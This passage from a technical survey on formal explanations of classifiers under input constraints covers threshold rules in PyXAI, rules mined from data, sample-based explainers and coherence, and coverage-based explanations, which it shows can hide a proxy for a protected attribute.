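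Approximating the network has the same effect as relaxing the constraint. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose output ranges enclose the original outputs. A set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but may include features the original does not need. They then enlarge the network step by step, which shrinks the explanation.

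Time limits also lengthen explanations, because the loop must keep any feature whose query times out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the example of a small classifier for breast-cancer data. The explanation keeps three of the nine features, but the solver found a counterexample for only one and timed out on the other two. On image networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, the usual procedure ran for hours per image without finding a single counterexample, so every feature in those explanations was kept only because its query was unresolved. De Palma and colleagues therefore report unresolved features separately from those with a counterexample.

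### Rules for decision trees

Decision trees compare numerical features with thresholds, and explanation software often gives each comparison its own yes-or-no variable. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, prefer this encoding because the resulting explanations apply to more people. "You got the loan because you earn at least $40,000" is more useful than "because you earn $45,000". But if the variables are independent, a completion can have an income both above $30,000 and below $20,000. The rule "above $30,000 implies above $20,000" prevents this. Because it is an if-then rule between two yes-or-no variables, it can be written as one linear inequality. A feature with n thresholds needs only n − 1 such rules, each linking two neighbouring thresholds, because these imply the rest.

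The Python library PyXAI derives these rules automatically from the feature types, according to its documentation page *Theories*. The user declares each feature as numerical, categorical or binary, or loads a file of types written by the library's preprocessor. For numerical features, PyXAI puts the thresholds in order. For categorical ones, it links the columns of the one-hot code so that no explanation asserts two values at once. A person has to declare the types because they cannot be inferred from the values alone. Audemard and colleagues point out that a dataset may code red, yellow and green as 0, 1 and 2, although "red is less than green" means nothing.

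The documentation includes a toy model that grants a loan to anyone earning at least $30,000, and to anyone earning at least $20,000 who has repaid an earlier loan. It refuses an applicant who earns $18,000 and has repaid nothing. Without the rule linking the two income thresholds, the smallest contrastive explanation changes only the answer to "at least $30,000?", so the applicant's income would be both at least $30,000 and below $20,000. With the rule, there are two contrastive explanations, and each changes two answers. The applicant could earn at least $30,000, which meets both thresholds, or earn at least $20,000 and repay a loan.

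The hitting-set duality implies that the abductive explanation "under 20,000 and under 30,000" shrinks to "under 20,000", while "under 30,000 and no repaid loan" stays the same.

The rules do not guarantee a short explanation. Another PyXAI example uses a forest of 100 trees for a credit-card dataset with 14 features. The forest uses 1,378 different comparisons, most of them thresholds on the six numerical features. With the rules switched on, the explanation of one decision contains 16 comparisons, which together restrict 13 of the 14 features. It may be this long partly because the example uses a type of explanation that must fix the output of more than half the trees individually. This type is easier to compute but can include comparisons that are not needed to fix the decision of the forest as a whole.

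Audemard and colleagues also worked out how the form of the rules affects how hard it is to explain a single tree. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the tree and the rules, and "exponential" means that the list of answers can be exponentially long.

| Task | No rules | Rules with two conditions | Other tractable rules | Any rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one abductive explanation | fast | fast | fast | NP-hard |
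| Find a smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| List all abductive explanations | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Find one contrastive explanation | fast | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | fast | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| List all contrastive explanations | fast | fast | exponential | exponential |

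Rules with two conditions, called Krom formulas, include the threshold rules and statements like "not both January and February". Rules are tractable if a program can quickly decide whether they imply a given "or" statement. Tractable rules include Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B and so on, then C", such as "if a shape is a rectangle and a diamond, then it is a square".

For a one-hot code, requiring at most one value takes only two-condition rules, while requiring at least one of the listed values takes a single rule with as many conditions as there are values. Whether to add the second constraint depends on whether the list is complete, which Audemard and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption for the colours of a traffic light and a doubtful one for the colours of a shirt. Adding it can make the number of smallest contrastive explanations exponential once each feature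 has three or more values.

With unrestricted rules, finding a single explanation is NP-hard even for a tree that makes only one comparison, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rules. Suppose the tree outputs 1 exactly when condition p holds. The empty set explains an output of 1 if the rules alone imply p, and deciding whether a set of logical rules implies a given condition is a classic hard problem. For neural networks, a single query is already NP-complete without constraints, so adding such rules does not move it into a harder class.

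### Transitions between time steps

Constraints can also link several inputs to the same network. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains networks that control a system, such as a robot, step by step. At each step the network takes the current state as input and outputs an action, which affects the next state. An explanation is a set of features at each step that together guarantee the whole sequence of actions. The constraint requires every state to be a legal successor of the one before.

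Their small example is a network with three inputs, run for two steps, where the third input has the same value at both steps. Fixing that input at the first step guarantees both actions, because the transition carries its value over to the second. Explaining the steps separately would require listing the input twice. A contrastive explanation that changes this input must change it at both steps.

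Several methods were tested on GridWorld, a simulation in which an agent with eight input features moves around a grid. The tests included 931 runs of up to 14 steps, and the averages cover the runs that finished within the time limit.

| Method | Uses the transitions | Average features | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | no | 34 | 1 s |
| Put all steps in one query | yes | 33 | 304 s |
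| Work forward one step at a time | yes | 18 | 1 s |

The transitions alone did not produce short explanations, since the single large query also used them and its explanations averaged 33 features. The difference from the forward method probably comes from the order in which the two methods test features. The benefit of using the transitions is much clearer when the search is for the smallest explanation. Bassan and colleagues' explanations averaged 35 features when they minimised each step separately and 7 when they took the transitions into account, but the time rose from 4 seconds to 39.

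The difference in running time comes from the encoding. A single query for k steps contains k copies of the network. The forward method needs only one copy per query. The features it has already fixed guarantee the earlier actions, so the query can treat them as known and include only the transitions between the earlier states.

### What current explainers of neural networks accept

Solvers like Marabou can handle all these constraints, but three recent programs that explain neural networks accept a much narrower range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency over a ball of fixed radius around the input. FaVeX, by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, lets each free feature move by at most ε in either direction, independently of the others. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with an optional limit on how many features may change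 at once. This limit helps the program find features it can free and does not reflect which combinations of feature values can occur.

A ball is a poor substitute for a constraint, although it excludes inputs far from the one being explained. In the two-feature network, if each feature can change by up to 0.1, the score never falls below 0.3 and the explanation is empty, even though the permitted input (0, 0) has the other class. If each can change by up to 0.3, the ball contains (0.3, 0.7), which breaks the constraint. A ball works even less well for one-hot codes, because with a radius below 1 it contains no other category, only inputs with fractional column values, while with a radius of 1 it contains every category and every invalid combination of columns.

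Boumazouza and colleagues' method gives each feature a single interval, so it cannot allow the values 1 and 4 while excluding 2 and 3. For categories, they recommend one-hot codes in an appendix, with each column as a separate feature between 0 and 1. No constraint links the columns, so the proof has to cover inputs with two categories at once, which can lengthen the explanation.

These programs are fast because the features are independent. FAME computes a linear function of the inputs that bounds how far a rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's. When each feature has its own interval, FAME can maximize this function by taking the worse end of each interval and adding up the results. A constraint such as x₂ ≤ x₁ breaks this shortcut, because the worst values of x₁ and x₂ may not be possible together. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took an average of 7.4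 seconds and returned 322 features, while VeriX+, an explainer that uses Marabou, took 185 seconds and returned 338.

The two approaches could work together. FAME can already pass its result to VeriX+, which uses exact queries to remove more features. Any set of features that FAME proves sufficient over the whole ball is also sufficient for the permitted inputs in that ball, so the exact queries could include a constraint that FAME ignored. The programs' published descriptions do not report that anyone has tried this.

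## Constraints taken from data, and how much they shorten explanations

A program can work out the rules for thresholds and one-hot codes from the feature types, but a rule such as "husbands are married" has to come from someone who knows the subject or from data. Yu and colleagues search the training data for if-then rules that have no exceptions.

### Mining rules without exceptions

Their program first deletes the column of classes, because the constraint should describe only the inputs. Then, for each remaining feature, it treats one of the values as a class and looks for rules that predict it. If the target is "status is married", for example, it looks for conditions on education, occupation and so on that only married people in the data meet.

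The search uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some logical conditions and satisfies as many others as it can. Here, the solver must find a rule with no exceptions in the data, and its objective is to keep the rule short. The program records each rule and excludes it before searching for the next. Every rule it returns is minimal, meaning that dropping any of its conditions would create an exception.

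In the six sample records from the census example, all husbands and wives are married, so "husband implies married" and "wife implies married" both qualify as constraints. "Everyone in sales is married" and "every woman is married" also qualify, because the solver cannot distinguish rules that are true by definition from rules that hold by coincidence in the sample. A larger dataset will contain an unmarried salesperson, which eliminates the false rule about sales, but it may not contain an exception to a false rule about a rare combination of values.

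Many rules are the same statement in different words. "A married man is a husband" means that every person is unmarried, or not a man, or a husband. Logicians call an "or" statement like this a clause. This clause also gives the rules "a married person who is not a husband is a woman" and "a man who is not a husband is not married". A clause with k parts stands for k rules. Once the program has found one of them, it gives the clause to the solver to block the rest. Yu and colleagues report that this makes the search much faster.

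The clause also implies that a man outside a family is not married, and this weaker constraint would have been enough to shorten the separated man's explanation.

Yu and colleagues limit rules to size five, counting the conclusion, because they noticed that long rules and rules that few records support rarely shorten an explanation. They compared their program with Eclat, a standard algorithm for mining association rules, which they restricted to rules without exceptions. Their program finished on all 62 datasets and Eclat on 58. Eclat also returned more rules because it cannot express "is not". If a feature can be 0, 1 or 2, Eclat needs two rules to cover "not 0".

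### Shorter "why", longer "why not"

Yu and colleagues started from 24 public datasets and cut the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave the 62 versions. They trained decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks (whose weights and signals take only two values) on each version. Each type of model averaged between 76 and 80 percent accuracy. Mining rules up to size five produced an average of 1,964 rules per dataset and took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62.

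The average rule held for about 99 percent of the rows in held-out data. This figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because an if-then rule holds trivially for any row that doesn't meet its conditions. The figure also doesn't prove that any particular rule is true.

They then listed up to 20 of the smallest explanations for every test row, with and without the rules. For four well-known datasets, they give the average size of the smallest abductive explanation:

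| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| *compas* (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| *lending* (loans) | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| *recidivism* (reoffending) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The reductions range from about 10 to 60 percent. The smallest is for boosted trees on *lending*, where the explanations had only two features to begin with. Some individual explanations shrank much more. For one binarized network, the smallest explanation fell from 17 features to 2.

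Contrastive explanations got longer, which is the only way their length can change under the theory. For binarized networks on *adult*, the average size of the smallest one rose from 1.40 to 2.15. In the most extreme case, a contrastive explanation for boosted trees grew from 1 feature to 15. Without the rules, all twelve averages for the smallest contrastive explanation were between 1.00 and 1.42, so changing a single feature was usually enough to flip the decision. By the hitting-set duality, each of those single features had to be in every abductive explanation. Many of the flips must have relied on inputs that break a mined rule, which is why excluding those inputs shortens the abductive explanations so much.

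The reported reductions are probably larger than a user would see, for two reasons. First, the table compares the smallest explanations, whereas the deletion loop returns whichever minimal set it reaches, which may be larger. Second, Yu and colleagues explained all the test rows, including any that break a mined rule. For such a row, the few features in the rule count as a sufficient set for any class, so the explanation is vacuous but short and would lower the averages.

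The rules had little effect on running time. The average time for an abductive explanation fell from 2 to 1 millisecond for decision lists and from 196 to 152 for binarized networks. For boosted trees it rose from 80 to 82, although Yu and colleagues describe a speed-up for all three. Contrastive explanations took longer, especially for boosted trees, where the average rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds. When Yu and colleagues used Eclat's longer lists of rules instead, both kinds of explanation took longer for boosted trees.

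Yu and colleagues also mined rules without a size limit and traced which ones each explanation depended on. Of the rules used in explanations, more than 98 percent on *compas* had size four or less, and more than 95 percent on *adult* had size five or less. The limit of five excludes more of them on *recidivism*, where between 26 and 29 percent were longer.

### Re-scoring LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Formal methods can also check heuristic explanations. Yu and colleagues used a solver to check whether the feature sets from LIME, SHAP and Anchor were sufficient, first over the full feature space and then under the mined rules. Anchor returns a set of features directly. LIME and SHAP give every feature a weight, so for these two they took the features whose weights favour the predicted class. The table gives the share of sets that passed.

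| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Adding the constraints leaves the heuristic explanations unchanged and can only make the test easier, because a set that is sufficient over the full feature space remains sufficient under any constraint. Scores therefore could not fall, and only the size of the increase is informative. For SHAP on decision lists, the score rose from 49.47 to 91.72 percent, so the failure rate dropped from about 51 percent to 8. Roughly five out of six failures depended entirely on inputs that break a mined rule. If the rules are true, earlier tests over the full feature space were much too strict on SHAP.

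The rise in scores is not evidence that the mined rules are true, because a false rule that excluded real people would also remove counterexamples and raise the scores. The remaining failures are more informative because each has a counterexample that obeys every mined rule, so the failure cannot be attributed to the impossible combinations that the rules exclude.

A method that always listed every feature would score 100 percent, so a high score doesn't mean that an explanation is good either. When Yu and colleagues ran the deletion loop on the heuristic explanations that had passed, it removed features from the vast majority of them, often many. It removed even more with the rules switched on. SHAP may therefore lead partly because its lists are long.

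The formal explanations were also usually faster to compute. With the rules, an abductive explanation of a binarized network took 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for Anchor, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. For boosted trees, however, SHAP was faster, taking 6 milliseconds compared with 82 for the formal method.

### The dataset as the constraint

Each additional rule can only shrink the set of permitted inputs. Suppose we collected every rule with no exceptions in the data, whatever its length, including rules with conclusions like "is not married". A rule that mentions all the features can forbid a single combination, so together these rules would forbid every combination missing from the data and permit only the rows of the dataset. Limiting the size of the rules saves time, and it is also what allows mined rules to permit people who were not in the data.

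Cooper and Amgoud study this extreme case. They call a set of features sufficient if the classifier gives the same output for every row of the dataset that agrees with the input on those features. The shortest such explanation is never longer than the shortest one under mined rules that all the rows satisfy, because the rows are a subset of the inputs those rules permit.

Finding such an explanation is easy. With m rows and n features, a program can test a set of features in one pass through the table, which takes about mn steps. The deletion loop needs n tests, so the total is about mn² steps, or four million for 10,000 rows and 20 features. The program needs only the classifier's outputs on the rows, not an encoding of the classifier, so the method also works for a model that nobody can inspect or that is too large for a verifier. Over the full feature space, by contrast, even testing a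 single set can be intractable.

Cooper and Amgoud give an example of a sample-based explanation that fails outside the sample. Their classifier outputs 1 when (f₁ and f₂) or (f₃ and f₄) holds. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the ordinary explanations are {f₁, f₂} and {f₃, f₄}. None of the six inputs in their sample has f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, so {f₁} is sufficient relative to the sample and replaces {f₁, f₂}. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) is a counterexample outside the sample.

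*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses this approach to get explanations that are rigorous relative to a sample, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same definition for explanations that treat the model as a black box. The sample can be the training data or the inputs that a tool such as LIME generates around the input being explained. The proof is exact but covers only the inputs in the sample. In the Korean travel surveys, a proof about the 5 percent sample would have left out 44 percent of the people.

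### Explanations that contradict each other

If explanations are defined over the full feature space and two decisions have different classes, no input can fit the explanations of both, because each explanation would guarantee its own class and the classifier gives only one. Cooper and Amgoud call this property coherence. The same argument works for any constraint, as long as the input that fits both explanations is permitted. When the dataset is the constraint, coherence fails for real inputs that the dataset lacks.

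Their example is a classifier that decides whether an animal is a mammal. One explanation is that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and another is that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both can be correct for every animal in the sample, but a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs, so together they imply that it is a mammal and that it isn't. Such contradictions arise only for combinations of features that are missing from the sample. If the sample included a platypus that the classifier counted as a mammal, laying eggs would no longer be sufficient for "not a mammal", and the contradiction would disappear.

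A better algorithm can't fix this. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, proved that no method based on a sample can always explain every row, return only minimal explanations and keep them coherent. Three rows with two features are enough for the proof:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

The only minimal explanation of the first row is f₂ = 1, because the third row also has f₁ = 0 but belongs to another class. For the same reason, the only minimal explanation of the second row is f₁ = 1. The input (1, 1) satisfies both explanations.

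Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up minimality, arguing that people have a right to an explanation and that it should not be wrong. They compare two ways of doing this on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. The minimal explanations are short. For example, an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. No animal in the data has both features, but the two conditions are compatible, so an input with both would count as a mammal and a bird. The explanations are therefore not coherent.

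One remedy is to keep only the explanations that can't conflict with any sufficient set for an animal of another class. The antelope's explanation is then coherent but of little use, because it grows to 14 of the 16 features, including that it has four legs, has a tail and doesn't fly.

The other remedy is to train a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every row, and to explain the tree over its full feature space. The antelope keeps its one-feature explanation, and the crow's becomes "feathers and no milk". These explanations are coherent because the tree gives every possible input exactly one class. But they explain the tree, which is one of many that fit the same rows and may disagree with the classifier outside the data.

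Amgoud and colleagues suggest that constraints on the input could resolve such conflicts. In the zoo example, a rule that no animal both produces milk and has feathers would make the two short explanations coherent, but someone would still have to establish that the rule holds for animals outside the zoo data.

### Association rules for trees and forests

Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, mine rules to improve both the predictions and the explanations of decision trees and random forests. They first rewrite the data in terms of the comparisons the trees make, such as "income above $50,000". Like Yu and colleagues, they accept only rules that have no exceptions in the training data. But they keep the class column, which Yu and colleagues leave out, so they get rules about the class as well as the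 inputs.

The program uses the rules about the class to correct the model. If a branch of a tree can contain inputs that a rule covers but ends in the other class, the program adds the rule's conditions to the end of the branch. Inputs that meet these conditions then get the rule's class, and all others keep theirs. Audemard and colleagues tested this on 13 datasets, with ten random training/test splits of each and up to 100 class rules per model. One of their three measures was the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. For forests, the F-score rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, typically by about 0.02 and at most from 0.78 to 0.87.

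The corrected models can be much larger and take longer to explain. On *biodegradation*, a dataset of chemicals, the average forest grew from about 12,600 nodes to 398,000, and the time to explain one decision rose from 0.09 seconds to about one second.

Audemard and colleagues add the rules about the inputs to a constraint that already contains the threshold and one-hot rules. Because arbitrary rules make even a single tree hard to explain, they use a weaker form of reasoning called unit propagation, which draws a conclusion from a rule only when every other part of the rule is already settled. It misses some consequences. For example, if b implies a, and b also implies not-a, then b must be false, but unit propagation does not derive this. The conclusions it does draw are all correct, so the explanations are valid under the constraint, though they may be longer than necessary. For forests,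 they again require the explanation to fix the output of more than half the trees individually.

In their toy example, a forest of three trees grants a loan to a 33-year-old who earns $52,000 and has a permanent job. Without rules mined from the data, the explanation is that the applicant is over 25, is not over 60 and earns more than $50,000. Suppose everyone in the data between those ages happens to earn more than $50,000. Adding that rule to the constraint shortens the explanation to the age range alone. A 40-year-old who earns $20,000 fits the shorter explanation but violates the rule, so the proof doesn't cover that person.

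To measure the effect on real data, Audemard and colleagues took 100 rows from each test set and discarded those that broke a mined rule, which avoids the vacuous explanations that may have affected the earlier study. For each remaining row they ran the deletion loop in 100 random orders and kept the shortest result. They used the original models, not the corrected ones, and rules of size two or three, starting with those that the most rows support. Over the 13 datasets, the average reductions in length come to:

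| Rules added, at most | Forests: median | Forests: largest | Trees: median | Trees: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 17% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 43% | 3% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 83% | 11% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 97% | 13% | 71% |

The results vary widely between datasets. For forests with up to 100,000 rules, explanations became 97 percent shorter on *cnae* but did not change on *balance*. The four largest reductions were all on datasets with about three rows per attribute or fewer. *cnae* has 1,080 rows and 856 attributes, and one of the others has 130 rows and 249 attributes. With so few rows per attribute, many rules will have no exceptions just by chance, so the largest reductions may come from the rules with the least evidence.

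By contrast, on *compas*, which has 6,172 rows and 11 attributes, 10,000 rules did not shorten explanations for forests, and 100,000 shortened them by 7 percent. Yu and colleagues had reported reductions of 21 to 37 percent on *compas*, but for other types of model and with longer rules. Their baseline also had no constraint, whereas the baseline of Audemard and colleagues already had one linking the thresholds and the one-hot columns.

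Computing an explanation took less than a second on average even with 100,000 rules, and mining the rules could take up to an hour, so time is not an obstacle. Checking the rules is harder. Audemard and colleagues point out that users can review the mined rules and keep only the ones they trust. A person could do that for 100 rules, but with that many the median reduction in explanation length was less than half a percent.

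## Explanations that name features the classifier does not use

A constraint can be true and still lead to a misleading explanation. Bob's prescription was a mild case. Once the constraint ruled out pregnant men, one explanation of the decision mentioned his sex, which rule B never uses. Cooper and Amgoud give a simpler example with two binary features. Their classifier outputs 1 exactly when f₁ = 0 and ignores f₂. The constraint excludes f₁ = 1 with f₂ = 0, so whenever f₂ is 0, f₁ is 0 too. For the input (0, 0), the only ordinary abductive explanation is {f₁}, but under the constraint, {f₂} is also an explanation. Cooper and Amgoud call this second explanation superfluous. It is logically correct, but f₂ is connected to the output only through the constraint.

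### A proxy in place of a protected attribute

This matters most when f₁ is an attribute that the classifier should not use. Suppose the classifier screens job applicants and outputs 1 to reject them. Let f₁ = 0 mean that the applicant is a woman, and f₂ = 0 mean that the applicant has a degree from a particular women's college. The constraint is then that no man has a degree from that college.

| Applicant | Sex (f₁) | College (f₂) | Output |
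|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, women's college | 0 | 0 | reject |
| Woman, other college | 0 | 1 | reject |
| Man, other college | 1 | 1 | accept |
| Man, women's college (impossible) | 1 | 0 | accept |

The classifier uses only the applicant's sex and rejects every woman. Yet an applicant from the women's college may receive the explanation {college}. The proof behind this explanation is valid because every possible applicant with that degree is a woman and is therefore rejected. She could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a degree from another college would have helped.

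The explanation she receives depends on the order in which the deletion loop tests the features. If it tests sex first, it finds that the college alone is sufficient and drops sex. An employer that wanted to hide its use of protected attributes could therefore test them first. This wouldn't work over the full feature space, because the man from the women's college is a counterexample to {college}, so every order ends with {sex}.

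The contrastive explanation becomes misleading too. Without the constraint it is {sex}. With it, the only permitted applicant whom the classifier accepts differs from her in both features, so the explanation grows to {sex, college}, which wrongly suggests that her college also counted against her. A simple test for discrimination changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes, but the constraint rules out the input that this test would need in her case. The test works for a woman from another college, because a man from the same college is permitted and the classifier accepts him. Gorji and Rubin list the study of classifier bias among the applications that their definition makes possible. This example suggests that an auditor who uses the definition should look at many decisions, because a single decision can hide the bias completely.

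### Redundant explanations, and very many of them

An explanation can also be redundant because another one already covers everyone it applies to. Cooper and Amgoud give a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {sex} and {pregnancy} are both explanations, with or without the constraint that only women can be pregnant. Under that constraint, however, {pregnancy} is redundant because {sex} already covers everyone who is pregnant.

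Cooper and Amgoud give an example of this redundancy in their slides *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*. The classifier checks only whether a person has a bachelor's degree, and everyone with a master's degree has a bachelor's. For a person with both, {master's degree} is a constrained explanation. Someone who hears it may spend money and a year or two on a master's degree that the classifier ignores.

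The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. Cooper and Amgoud's construction has n binary features, and the classifier outputs the value of the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least k of the others are 1, where k is n/2 rounded down. For example, with n = 21, the first 20 features could be answers to exam questions, each right or wrong, and the last feature, which the classifier outputs, could be whether the student passed, with a pass mark of 10.

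Take a candidate who answered everything correctly. Without the constraint, the only explanation of the output is {result}. With the constraint, any ten correct answers guarantee a pass, so every set of ten questions is also an explanation. There are 184,756 such sets. (Cooper and Amgoud's formula counts the ways to choose k features out of n, but it should be out of n − 1, because the last feature isn't one of the candidates.)

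A program that computes only one explanation is quite likely to return one of these sets. The deletion loop keeps the result only if it has dropped at least 11 questions before reaching it. If the order is random, the loop keeps the result in 10 cases out of 21. In the other 11, the candidate receives a list of ten questions, none of which the classifier uses.

### Choosing explanations by coverage

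Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare explanations by how many permitted inputs they apply to:

1. The coverage of a set of features is the set of all permitted inputs that agree with v on those features.
2. One set subsumes another if its coverage includes everything in the other's coverage. It strictly subsumes the other if it also covers something more.
3. A coverage-based explanation is a set that is sufficient under the constraint and that no other sufficient set for the same decision strictly subsumes.

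Over the full feature space, dropping a feature is the only way to make a set more general. Under a constraint, one set can be more general than another without having fewer features. In the hiring example, {sex} and {college} each contain one feature, but {sex} covers all women, including those from the women's college. The definition therefore keeps {sex} and discards {college}.

| Decision | Kept | Permitted inputs covered | Discarded | Permitted inputs covered |
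|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | {sex} | 2 of 3 | {college} | 1 |
| Pregnant woman | {sex} | 2 of 3 | {pregnancy} | 1 |
| Exam candidate | {result} | 616,666 of 1,048,576 | any ten answers | 1,024 |
| Majority vote on (1, 1, 0) | {a} and {b} | 3 of 5 each | {c} | 1 |
| Head-injury patient | not in age groups 6 or 7, motor 5, pupils 1 | 6,400 of 161,280 | age group 1, motor 5, pupils 1 | 1,280 |

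In the majority vote, the discarded explanation is the odd one that used a vote against the output to explain it. The result is also good in Bob's case. The explanation that mentions his sex is discarded because "flu and male" covers only the men among the people covered by "flu and not pregnant".

Gorji and Rubin saw no basis for choosing between the head-injury patient's two explanations. Cooper and Amgoud's definition provides a basis, but the resulting explanation is longer.

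A coverage-based explanation may contain unnecessary features, because adding a feature that the constraint already implies leaves the coverage unchanged. Suppose the constraint is that f₃ is 1 exactly when f₁ and f₂ are both 1. For an input with all three at 1, the sets {f₁, f₂}, {f₃} and {f₁, f₂, f₃} have the same coverage, so if one of them is a coverage-based explanation, they all are. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define two narrower forms. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no smaller one, which rules out {f₁, f₂, f₃}. The preferred explanations consist of one minimal explanation from each group with the same coverage, so a user would see either {f₁, f₂} or {f₃}.

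Four of the head-injury patient's eight constrained explanations have the larger coverage and are minimal coverage-based explanations. Only one of the four is preferred, but the definition doesn't require it to be the shortest, so it could be the one that consists of nine denials.

### What the remedy costs and guarantees

Checking whether an ordinary or constrained explanation is sufficient takes one search for a counterexample. Checking whether an explanation is coverage-based is harder. To show that a set S fails, a program has to find another set T that is sufficient, covers everything S covers, and covers at least one input that S doesn't. The first two conditions require a proof about all permitted inputs for each candidate T, and a solver built to find a single counterexample can't do this in one query.

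Cooper and Amgoud prove that the problem is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this class have the form "for every x there is a y such that...", and complexity theorists generally believe that the hardest of them can't be solved with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary solver.

Finding a coverage-based explanation is not much harder than checking one. The program starts from any sufficient set and searches for another that strictly subsumes it. If it finds one, it switches to that set and repeats the search. With n features, this takes at most n checks, and another 2n ordinary solver calls make the result minimal. Finding a preferred explanation takes the same amount of computation, since any minimal explanation can represent its group.

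If the dataset is the constraint, all of these explanation problems can be solved in polynomial time. With m rows and n features, finding a coverage-based explanation takes about m²n² steps, compared with mn² for an ordinary sample-based one. For 10,000 rows and 20 features, that is 40 billion steps instead of four million.

Cooper and Amgoud also compare the definitions on seven properties. All the definitions provide a non-empty explanation for every decision and never return one that violates the constraint. Explanations of decisions with different classes never contradict each other, as long as the guarantee covers all permitted inputs. The definitions differ on the other three properties.

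| Property | Constrained | Coverage-based | Minimal coverage-based | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature can be dropped | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No explanation of a decision is strictly more general than another | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No two explanations of a decision have the same coverage | no | no | no | yes |

Only the preferred form has all seven properties. When the dataset replaces the space of permitted inputs, it can produce contradictory explanations, such as those for the mouse and the eagle, but it keeps the other six properties. The sample-based versions of the other two forms lose another property, because a dataset with a missing row may not show that one explanation is more general than another.

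### Coverage in PyXAI

The PyXAI library computes coverage-based explanations, which it calls "coverage reasons", for decision trees and random forests. In an example on PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* page for forests, three trees decide on a loan. The forest grants the loan if the applicant earns more than $20,000, earns more than $30,000 or has a permanent job. For an applicant with a permanent job who earns $33,000, each condition is a minimal explanation by itself. Only "more than $20,000" and "permanent job" are coverage reasons, because "more than $30,000" is less general than "more than $20,000". The function returns one of the two, depending on the order in which it goes through the features.

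Raw explanations can be very long on real data. For a forest of 100 trees trained on the Australian credit dataset, the coverage reason for one decision contains 473 of the forest's 1,473 conditions, because the function maximises generality and doesn't remove conditions that others imply. PyXAI then merges the conditions on each feature and prints nine short statements about nine of the 14 features. For the same dataset, PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* page for single trees gives an explanation with six conditions, none of them redundant.

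The example constraints in PyXAI's *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)* are threshold and one-hot rules. These rules link conditions on the same feature, so they can't make a college a proxy for an applicant's sex. The examples therefore remove redundant thresholds but don't test whether coverage removes proxies.

The restriction makes the search much easier. If the rules link only conditions on the same feature, an explanation is a separate range of values for each feature. One explanation is at least as general as another exactly when each of its ranges includes the corresponding range of the other. A program can therefore widen the ranges one at a time, with an ordinary sufficiency check at each step, without searching through alternative sets. This shortcut fails when rules link different features, and the program must then solve the harder problem that Cooper and Amgoud analysed.

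### Where coverage doesn't help

The remedy works in Cooper and Amgoud's examples because a single value of the feature the classifier uses covers every input with the same output. This is often not true of numerical features. In the two-feature network from the section on solver queries, the constraint x₂ ≤ x₁ keeps the hidden neuron at 0, so the score of every permitted input is x₁ − 0.2, regardless of x₂. Still, {x₁} and {x₂} are both constrained explanations for the input (0.6, 0.4).

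The coverage of {x₁} is all permitted inputs with x₁ = 0.6, where x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.6. The coverage of {x₂} is all permitted inputs with x₂ = 0.4, where x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1. The two share only the input (0.6, 0.4), so neither subsumes the other and both are coverage-based explanations. Comparing the sizes of their coverage wouldn't favor either one, since each is a line segment of length 0.6. A user could therefore be told that the network chose class 1 "because x₂ is 0.4", although x₂ = 0.4 matters only because it forces x₁ to be at least 0.4.

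Allowing ranges in explanations would solve this case. The condition "x₁ is greater than 0.2" covers every permitted input in class 1, including all those with x₂ = 0.4, so it would replace {x₂}. PyXAI's explanations of trees already use such thresholds.

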